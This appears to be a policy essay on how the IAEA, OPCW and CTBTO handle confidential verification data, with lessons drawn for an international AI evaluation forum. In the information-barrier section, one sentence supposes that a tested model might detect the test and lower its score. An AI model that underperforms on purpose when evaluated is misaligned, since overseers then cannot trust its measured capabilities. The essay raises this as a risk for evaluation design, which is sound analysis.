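Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards, which are the accounts, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check their nuclear material. The model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It may share information with its 35-member Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the IAEA's duties require. A member country outside the Board has no right under this paragraph to another country's inspection data.

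The Agency also protects secrets by limiting what it collects, since it is allowed to request only the minimum information it needs. If a government considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on site instead of taking copies to Vienna. In the United States, a company that wants this treatment must identify the document and explain why. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the Agency.

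A government can refuse an individual inspector at any time, and the Agency then has to propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The right to refuse inspectors lets a government keep out suspected spies, but also lets it remove the people who know its programme best. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors in the country.

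In 1997 the Agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. By the end of 2025, 144 states had brought such a protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003 but has not brought it into force. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" to protect secrets, with rules on handling information, staff duties and what happens after a breach. Governments wanted this protection before they accepted the wider inspections. The Board endorsed the confidentiality rules in March 1997, and the protocol's drafters had assumed it would do so before or when the protocol was adopted, according to a letter from Iran's ambassador in IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

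The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets a government limit what inspectors see in order to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The government might cover a piece of equipment or keep inspectors out of one room, but they must still be able to establish whether the site contains undeclared nuclear material.

The Agency's Statute forbids staff to disclose secrets they learn at work, and its staff regulations extend this duty to former staff. The duty is harder to enforce against former staff because the Agency can no longer dismiss them. The safeguards department keeps its data on a separate computer system and gives access only to staff who need it, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). However, a small group for each country assesses everything the Agency knows about that country,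 since the signs of a secret programme may be scattered among trade records, photographs and inspection results.

### Inspecting centrifuges without learning their design

A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of machines, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. The same machines can produce fuel for a power station or, if the operator rearranges the pipes, material for a bomb. Operators had reason to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls, because the machines' design is a trade secret and could help another country build a weapon. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

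In November 1980 the six countries that held gas centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite project with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear authority. They took two and a half years to agree on a method called limited-frequency unannounced access (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where the centrifuges run. They weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave the plant and measure how enriched the contents are, which shows whether any declared uranium is missing.

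An operator could still cheat by secretly bringing in extra uranium, or by enriching some uranium further than declared and diluting it later. Inspectors therefore also enter the cascade halls a few times a year at short notice. They look for changes to the pipes and can measure the enrichment of the gas from outside the pipes, without opening a centrifuge. The notice has to be short because an operator with several days' warning could put the pipes back. The operator limits what inspectors can learn about the machines by restricting how often they come and what they do inside.

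The governments reached this agreement without settling their larger disputes. Germany and Japan, for example, disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should look for undeclared activities at all. AI negotiators could do the same and agree on what an evaluator may do inside a company before they agree on how dangerous AI is. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a participant recalls still negotiating the arrangements in 1985, more than four years after the project began. AI negotiators would have to move faster, because new models come out only weeks apart.

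### Measurements that inspectors never see

Inspectors can read their own instruments at a civilian plant, but plutonium from dismantled warheads is harder to check because the readings can reveal how a weapon works. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which is described in slides from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). The IAEA needed to reach its own credible conclusions, but the NPT obliged the two governments to keep weapon designs from IAEA inspectors, who come from many countries.

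The three parties designed equipment that would measure a closed container and hide the measurements. Detectors record the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the container. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a computer then checks whether plutonium is present, which types of plutonium atom it contains, and how much of it there is. The computer compares the results with limits agreed beforehand and shows the inspectors only whether the container has passed. The part of the system that holds back the detailed readings is called an information barrier. Inspectors would then seal the container and monitor it.

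Both sides have to trust this equipment. The inspectors need to know that it would fail a container that doesn't hold what the host declared, and the host needs to know that it won't leak the readings. If the host builds the equipment, the inspectors may suspect that it passes everything. If the inspectors bring it, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on the problem together and jointly wrote *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American demonstration of similar equipment, where the Russian visitors chose which sample the system should measure a second time, making the result harder to fake. The hosts also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the information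 barrier.

Technical work on the system progressed further than political agreement to use it. Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither government had yet made a legal commitment to use the system. The IAEA had discussed arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States, but relations and priorities changed and the initiative ended. Scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, seven years after the end of the initiative it was meant for.

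An AI forum could use an information barrier to test a company's secret model with secret questions. The company would not see the questions, the forum would not see the weights, and both would learn only whether the model's score had crossed a limit. The forum would still need proof that the company had supplied the right model, and that the model had not detected the test and lowered its score. A pass-or-fail result would also omit the reasons behind it, which can matter as much as the conclusion, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. The method suits questions that both sides can define in advance, but would probably miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

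### Satellite images of North Korea

The Agency has no spies or satellites, so it sometimes depends on governments that do. The best-known case began with the Agency's inspections in North Korea, which started in June 1992. Some of the results did not match the country's declaration. The IAEA says such mismatches are common and closer investigation usually resolves them, but in North Korea some major ones remained. The Agency's analysis suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. On 9 February 1993 the Director General requested access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, but the country refused.

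Later that month, the Board's members met in a closed session and saw American satellite photographs that appeared to show North Korea had disguised a waste store at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The photographs gave the Board a reason to suspect concealment, which the inspectors' laboratory results could not show by themselves. But those results made the photographs much harder to dismiss as American propaganda, because the Agency had found the mismatch through its own work.

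On 25 February and again on 18 March, the Board called on North Korea to cooperate, according to the IAEA. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, it found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the finding did not get the inspectors into the two sites. The Board then informed every member of its conclusion in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, though only the Board had seen the photographs. An AI forum could similarly share its conclusions with all members while showing the confidential evidence only to a smaller group.

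Governments were already losing their monopoly on satellite images. Leonard Doyle reported in the Independent that researchers at King's College London had bought commercial images of North Korea for £1,500 each. They compared images from 1986 and 1990 and saw large construction works at Yongbyon. By 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images, so it could check some of what governments told it about a site.

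### How the Agency tests intelligence

Intelligence is a very small part of the information the IAEA receives. Governments send it about 700,000 accounting entries a year on their nuclear material, and its inspectors add their own measurements. When one government supplies information about another, IAEA staff assess whether the source is credible and the technical details are correct, and compare the claim with everything else they know about the country, according to the agency. If the claim still matters, they raise it with the country concerned before taking further steps, which may include an inspection. After such checks, the IAEA has judged some of this information accurate and some not credible.

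A case from 2003 shows why the checks are necessary. The United States gave the Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Staff compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and in March the Agency told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. A forum that had passed the documents on without checking them would have given credibility to a forgery shortly before the Iraq war.

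Members disagree about how far the Agency should rely on foreign intelligence. The 2014 document came out of a dispute over plans to judge each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Russia and others worried that the Agency would give such intelligence too much weight. The Agency held six technical meetings with members and replied that it would not act on any information without thorough analysis. Such analysis guards against false information better than against selective information. A government with good satellites can report a rival's secret building but not an ally's, and checking that report would not reveal the omission.

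Secrecy also makes it harder for the accused to reply. When the Agency investigated Iran's past nuclear work in 2008, some governments would not let it give Iran copies of the documents they had supplied. These governments had sources to protect, but Iran could reasonably object that it could not examine the evidence against it. A UN body that received AISI's or CAISI's test results would face the same objection from a developer or its government. The body could answer more convincingly if it had its own evaluators to repeat part of the test.

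### Leaks and the dispute with Iran

The Agency's confidential reports to the Board reach more people than paragraph 5 might suggest. The Agency distributes them through a website called GovAtom. Iran wrote in its 2021 letter that the site had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including people who had left their countries' missions. Many diplomats could therefore leak a report, and the Agency cannot dismiss or discipline them.

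Iran has complained for two decades about how the Agency protects its information. In 2005 it asked for better protection because its nuclear sites were at risk of armed attack. In a 2021 letter, it asked the Agency to limit the reports to Board members, investigate a complaint about a former head of safeguards and consider a confidentiality commission like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. These requests were reasonable, and closing old accounts would be an easy start. Iran also wanted the right to approve the publication of any report on its nuclear activities, which would let a government under suspicion decide what the public learned about it.

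In June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iranian officials accused the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the way for the strikes. Grossi replied that the Agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's parliament voted that month to suspend cooperation with the Agency, which withdrew its inspectors in early July.

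The accusations have since become more direct. In November 2026 Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) includes no evidence for the charge and reports that the Agency did not immediately reply. Ten days later, Iran's foreign ministry blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks of the Agency's reports to Western media, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

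The evidence for the leaks is strong, whoever is responsible. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) relied on a confidential report that the Agency had sent to members that day. The article also described a letter in which Iran asked the Agency to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the Iranian programme. ABC News's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) had described another confidential report in June. Leaked reports to the Board do not show that Agency officials gave inspection data to Israel or the United States, which would be a much worse breach.

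Inspectors have still not seen the sites bombed in June 2025, and they cannot verify what happened to Iran's stock of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but not while the American president is threatening further attacks. The Agency calls the lack of information a proliferation concern, has proposed gradual technical steps and says it could restart inspections at short notice. Better confidentiality might not be enough to bring the inspectors back, because it would remove one of Iran's complaints but would not protect its sites from attack.

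### Counting uranium and judging models

Some of the Agency's methods would suit an AI forum. The forum could let evaluators read sensitive documents only on a company's premises, keep test data on a separate network, and allow a developer to refuse an evaluator who used to work for a competitor. It would need to limit these refusals, because a developer could otherwise reject all the best evaluators.

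The Agency's right to inspect is harder for supporters of an "IAEA for AI" to reproduce. Its inspectors can enter a plant because the country has accepted a legal duty to declare its nuclear material and let the Agency check it. Iran's refusal breaks a rule that the Board can cite, whereas Anthropic broke no such rule when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The nuclear duty is also weakest for the countries that matter most to AI. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so they accept inspections only under voluntary agreements, at facilities the Agency selects from those they have offered.

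Nuclear inspectors also compare the amount of material recorded in a plant's books with the amount they measure, and state the difference along with the possible error. If the books show 500 kilograms and the inspectors find 497, with an error of up to two kilograms either way, the operator has to explain the shortfall. AI models can't be accounted for in this way. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A model's hacking ability isn't a fixed quantity either, because its score varies with the test. A forum could count the chips in a data centre, but it would still have to test the models to learn what they can do.

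Nuclear and AI inspections also produce different secrets. A nuclear inspector can establish that no uranium is missing without learning how to build a bomb, and the Agency's rules help ensure this. An AI evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network may have to let it develop a working attack. The forum then holds a dangerous secret that did not exist before the test, and asking the company for less information would not prevent this.

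## How the OPCW shared the Salisbury findings

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to decide who may read a finding that could help someone make a weapon. In April 2018 it confirmed the identity of the nerve agent used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. It published a short summary but put the agent's name and chemical structure in a classified report for its member governments. The OPCW has 193 members, almost every state in the world, including Russia, which Britain accused of the attack.

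### From the hospital to the laboratories

The attack on 4 March 2018 left Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia critically ill. British scientists identified the nerve agent, but other governments would have had to trust Britain's finding. Britain therefore asked the OPCW for technical assistance, as Iraq had done in 2016 and 2017, according to a British statement to the OPCW. The Director-General explained in the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) that the organisation's task was to identify the chemical from samples its own team collected.

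The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how an OPCW team took blood from the Skripals and a third patient, Nicholas Bailey, after checking their identities against official photo documents. The team also collected samples from places in Salisbury that might still be contaminated, and kept a record of everyone who handled them. British officials told the team which chemical they had found and showed it their data, so the independence of the result depended on the OPCW's own samples and on the outside laboratories that analysed them. The team also took portions of Britain's samples so that the laboratories could check the British analysis directly.

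The OPCW uses laboratories in several countries and updates its list of approved laboratories after each round of proficiency tests. Four approved laboratories analysed the Salisbury samples, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. They confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
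| 21–23 March 2018 | OPCW team collects samples | 17–19 |
| 11 April 2018 | Britain receives the full report | 38 |
| 12 April 2018 | OPCW publishes the summary | 39 |
| 16 October 2018 | Three states propose adding related agents to the treaty's lists | 226 |
| 27 November 2019 | Members agree to the additions | 633 |
| 7 June 2020 | The additions take effect | 826 |

The OPCW needed about three weeks from the first samples to the published summary. It could work this quickly because it already had trained inspectors, approved laboratories and rules for secret material, and because Britain wanted the team to come.

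### Who could read the full report

The two-page summary confirms Britain's identification of the chemical but does not name it or say who carried out the attack. According to the summary, the chemical's name and structure are in the full classified report, which is "available to States Parties". Britain told the OPCW's members that it had asked for the full report to go to all of them, and that the organisation had responded quickly.

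Russia, which denied responsibility, complained in a statement circulated by the United Nations (2018) that Britain had kept the chemical's name out of the public summary. The complaint was somewhat valid for journalists and independent chemists, who could not check the finding, but much less so for the Russian government, which could read the full report as an OPCW member. Iran, by contrast, could not see some of the IAEA's evidence against it in 2008.

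After a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, Britain again asked for the full report to go to every member and for the summary to be made public. The OPCW said two laboratories had analysed the samples and found the same chemical as in Salisbury. It published the summary on 4 September.

The Salisbury case is good evidence that a body with nearly universal membership can circulate a hazardous finding to governments that distrust one another. But some of those governments would have learned little from it. The Soviet Union had developed this group of agents, called Novichoks, during the Cold War, and Britain had publicly named the group before the OPCW's team arrived. The attackers already had the agent, so keeping its structure out of the summary was mainly a precaution against others who might copy it.

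Britain wanted the OPCW's report to circulate. It was the victim, the information came from its territory, and it gained support by letting other governments check its findings. An AI developer with an embarrassing test result would want to keep it confidential, and the developer's government might too. The case does not show what the OPCW would have done if Britain had refused to share the information.

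Some AI findings would also be much riskier to circulate to 193 governments than the Salisbury report. Someone who learns a nerve agent's name still needs materials, skill and a laboratory to make it, while a working attack on hospital software can be copied and used the same day.

### Adding the agents to the public lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all use of toxic chemicals as weapons, but its strictest rules on declarations and inspections apply to chemicals on its public lists, which did not include the Novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to the lists on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

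Russia objected at first. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its proposal to add further types of chemical. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Chemistry World reports that these were the first additions to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW formally notified its members, according to Costanzi Research.

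The OPCW withheld the name of one agent, but its members later published information about the group of agents to which it belonged. They did so because companies and customs officers cannot follow a rule that does not identify the chemicals it covers. Under an AI treaty, developers would likewise need to know which capabilities counted as dangerous, even if the tests for them stayed secret.

Although the change only helped enforce an existing ban, negotiating it took more than 13 months from the first proposal, which would be much too slow for AI models.

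### The rules on confidential information

States accepted the OPCW's confidentiality rules when they joined the treaty, which includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under the annex, the organisation, like the IAEA, may require only the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state it came from says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. The organisation must tell a government at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities in its territory.

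The OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy divides this information into three levels.

| Level | Likely effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the treaty, a state or a company | Routine letters and general inspection results |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and unpublished details of production |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, laboratory results and site plans |

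A document's classification level determines how carefully people must store and handle it, and a separate decision determines who may read it. Even a Highly Protected report can therefore go to every member if they all need it. An AI forum could adopt the same distinction, since a finding may be very sensitive and still concern every government whose hospitals use the affected software.

OPCW members routinely receive one another's declarations about chemicals and facilities, along with general reports on inspections. The OPCW's confidentiality policy treats their need for this information as unconditional, because each state has to judge whether the others are complying with the treaty. The IAEA shares much less with members outside its Board. The OPCW sends documents to registered users over a secure system, including redacted declarations twice a year (OPCW, 2025). A state can receive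 other confidential material only for a particular purpose, and the state it concerns normally has to agree.

Under this system, governments choose the classification, so a company's secrets are safe only if its government protects them. The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. An AI developer would probably ask for more protection, since a leaked model could cost it billions of dollars.

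If a breach of confidentiality leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, a confidentiality commission considers the case. OPCW member states appoint its 20 experts, four from each of five regions. The commission first tries to mediate, then can write a report with non-binding recommendations, although two states in a dispute can agree in advance to accept its ruling. It held its 26th annual meeting in 2024, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). Iran has asked the IAEA to consider creating a similar body, but a commission without binding powers could do little to settle a dispute that serious.

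### Managed access in challenge inspections

Britain invited the OPCW's inspectors, but the treaty also provides for inspections that a state does not want. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The accused state can use managed access, as in IAEA inspections. It may, for example, remove sensitive papers, switch off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way.

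Letting inspectors choose records at random would work well in an AI inquiry. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could have learned more from a random sample of transcripts than from OpenAI's first selection, and OpenAI would not have had to give access to its whole archive.

The OPCW's policy also covers secrets that inspectors pick up by accident. Dust on clothing or equipment can reveal what a plant makes, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or leave equipment behind. They are not allowed to record information unrelated to the treaty. An AI evaluator's laptop could also stay on the developer's premises, although the evaluator would still remember what was on it.

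Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested one since 1997. The organisation trains for such inspections, but 51 states had not designated the airports or other entry points where a team could arrive. Governments have preferred to request technical assistance on their own territory, as Britain did. Requesting a challenge inspection is a more serious accusation, and an inspection that found nothing might help a guilty state claim innocence.

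Members have chosen milder steps even in serious cases. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned, 45 states formally asked Russia in October 2021 to explain within 10 days what it had done about the case, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 the American think tank FDD (2026), which wanted the OPCW to investigate in Russia, pointed out that members had not started a formal investigation. Five European states sent Russia another request for clarification on 5 March, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

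The OPCW may also find it harder to pay for its work. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. An AI forum with the same funding rules would be vulnerable to a large member that disliked its findings or paid late.

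### The attempted break-in and the Douma leaks

On 13 April 2018, the day after the Salisbury summary came out, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and the Dutch government expelled them. In October, the government disclosed that the men had parked a car containing equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. It also said they had planned to travel on to a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia denied the accusations.

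Russia had a right to the full Salisbury report, so sharing findings with every member does not remove the motive to spy. The OPCW's network also held material that members do not normally see, such as internal messages and unfinished analysis. An AI forum would have to protect the computers of its evaluators, and of every laboratory that helped them, from its own members.

The OPCW had more trouble with its own staff over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack on 7 April 2018 in the Syrian town of Douma. The final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. In May a website published an inspector's assessment that disputed part of the evidence. WikiLeaks posted an internal email in November and five more documents in December, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*.

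The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blames two former inspectors. External investigators interviewed 29 people and found that one inspector, against instructions, had asked university professors to help with his assessment and had given them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. The second had kept discussing confidential evidence with staff after leaving. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

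The OPCW called the breaches deliberate and serious. Its policy allows it to censure former employees, ban them from future jobs or withdraw financial benefits, and it can lift their immunity from prosecution in a serious case. The OPCW announced no such penalty in its published report. Instead, it promised more training, a yearly declaration by staff that they understood their duties, and a review of its rules.

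The report also argues that the assessment was incomplete because its author had not seen the later witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' work. This is a fair reason to give the assessment less weight than the final report. But the OPCW was defending its own conclusions, and outsiders could not compare all the evidence. A former inspector maintained, in testimony circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the team had had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had taken place.

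Evaluators at an AI forum would sometimes disagree about a model too, and could not explain their disagreement publicly without revealing information they had promised to keep secret. The forum could let dissenting evaluators attach their view to the confidential report, so member governments could read both views and ask for another test.

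## How the CTBTO gives every member the same data

The IAEA and the OPCW examine evidence and report a conclusion to governments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear tests, sends its measurements to every member and leaves each government to decide what happened. Its members therefore have little reason to argue about who may see the evidence. They can still disagree about what the evidence means, and a country that hosts a monitoring station can stop the station from transmitting data.

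The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026). It cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine have not, so the CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission. It has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, and it already runs most of the monitoring system the treaty calls for.

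### Sensors in 89 countries

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, makes sound and may release radioactive material. The CTBTO's network is designed to detect all three. The full plan includes 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear, and 80 that collect radioactive particles. Half of the particle stations are also meant to detect radioactive gases. By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified 293 of the 321 stations and 14 of the 16 supporting laboratories, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

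Seismic waves show within minutes where an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but they don't prove that it was nuclear. Radioactive gas can, although it may take weeks to reach a station or never escape from underground.

The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, where computers combine the signals to locate each event and analysts correct the results. The centre also marks events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, so that a small country doesn't have to examine thousands of tremors itself. The communications network carries an average of 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day, which is small enough to fit on a memory stick.

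### Equal access and its limits

Article IV of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), entitles all member states to "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", including the raw readings and the International Data Centre's analysis. A state can ask the data centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, but every other state may see the result, so no government can use the organisation to build a private case against a rival.

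The CTBTO provides its data to states that have signed the treaty, even though the treaty has not taken effect. Iran and Israel can both receive the data, as can China and the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

A government that cannot interpret seismic records gains little from equal access to them. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025, and has given equipment to 19. It also distributes analysis software. An AI forum that sent evaluation logs to every member would have to provide similar help, or some members would be unable to use them.

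People outside governments have no right to the data. The treaty requires states to keep confidential anything the organisation gives them in confidence, and the organisation must protect what it learns about civil and military sites. But the treaty also specifies that it does not restrict scientific exchange. At the end of 2025, 28 research contracts gave 60 users in 13 countries free access to selected data, and 22 states had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings.

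These limits are much looser than the IAEA's, mainly because the data are less dangerous. A seismic record shows the time, place and approximate size of an explosion, but almost nothing about how to build a bomb.

### From detection to briefing in September 2017

North Korea's largest nuclear test took place on 3 September 2017 at 03:30 UTC. Everything in the table except the briefing comes from the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

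| Time after the explosion | What members received |
|---|---|
| Within minutes | Raw data from the stations |
| About 60 minutes | First automatic analysis |
| 4 to 6 hours | More refined automatic analysis |
| Same day | Technical briefing in Vienna |
| 2 days | Bulletin checked by human analysts |
| 236 days | Update confirming that no station had detected radioactivity from the test |

On the day of the test, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, announced that staff were preparing to brief members (*CTBTO Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo on the unusual seismic event*, 2017). The briefing was open to all members, according to the CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017).

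The first automatic estimate used 36 seismic stations and put the magnitude at 5.8. Analysts later used 131 stations, raised the magnitude to 6.1 and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. A government that acted on the first estimate would have had the right country and roughly the right place, but underestimated the explosion's size.

The CTBTO described the event as consistent with a man-made explosion and left governments to judge whether it was nuclear. That was easy to judge because North Korea had announced the test itself. No radioactive evidence of the test ever emerged. After the 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon about 55 days later, according to CTBTO records.

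This is far faster than the 39 days the OPCW needed to publish its Salisbury summary, but the CTBTO had an advantage because its instruments were already running when the explosion happened, whereas the OPCW had to send people to collect samples.

### The same data and opposite conclusions

Small explosions are harder to judge. In February 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd (2026), the CTBTO's head, responded in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network can detect nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd (2026) added 11 days later that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, around the time of the alleged test. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that both were far below that level and that the organisation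 could not establish their cause from these data alone.

China called the accusation groundless. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and the United States continued to treat the event as a test. Equal access let other governments check the American claim against records that neither side had selected, though it did not settle the dispute. Those governments could see that something had happened at the stated time and that the evidence for a nuclear explosion was weak.

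The detection limit is public, so a government planning a secret test knows how small to make it. An AI forum that published the score at which a model counts as dangerous would give developers a similar limit to stay under.

### The Russian stations that went silent

The treaty puts the network under the organisation's authority, but the host states own and operate the stations. On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Two days later the CTBTO announced that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

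Russia also hosted seven of the network's radionuclide detectors (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*), which could have helped identify the radioactive material the accident had released. Zerbo published a simulation in which the plume reached the stations at Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. In the days after the explosion, four Russian stations stopped sending radionuclide data, though Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, counted five silent stations. At least one was transmitting again by 20 August, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

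Russian authorities blamed the outages on network problems, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019). Stations sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. In 2025 the CTBTO carried out maintenance or gave technical support at more than 130 of them, and its communications links were unavailable 3.4% of the time. If each of the seven Russian stations were independently unavailable 3.4% of the time, at least four would be down together in about one in 23,000 checks. A fault in a shared national network could cut off several at once, so this doesn't prove tampering, but the timing makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

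The researcher Jeffrey Lewis argued that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data (Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019)). This was true of the explosion, which other stations had already detected, but less true of the radioactive material, because particles disperse and decay on their way to a foreign detector. Russia could not hide the accident, but the outage deprived other governments of some of the best evidence about its cause.

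Everyone could at least see that data were missing, because the stations normally report continuously. AI evaluators have no such baseline, so when a developer keeps a worrying test result to itself, other people usually don't know the test took place.

### Inspections that nobody can yet request

Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a nuclear test will be able to request an inspection of the suspected site. The request can rest on the network's data, the member's own technical intelligence, such as satellite images, or both. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* sets tight deadlines.

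| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General passes it to the accused state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General sends it to all members |
| 96 hours | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive at the border |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors send a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council adds up to 70 days |

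The accused state gets up to 72 hours to explain itself before the vote. An inspection needs 30 votes from the 51-member Council, so it fails if 22 members oppose it, abstain or stay away. This makes it much easier to block than an OPCW challenge inspection.

Once an inspection is approved, the accused state cannot refuse the inspectors entry, though it may protect unrelated secrets, as in IAEA inspections. After the inspectors submit their progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council (26 members) votes to stop it. The inspectors need a majority vote in favour to drill or to stay beyond 60 days.

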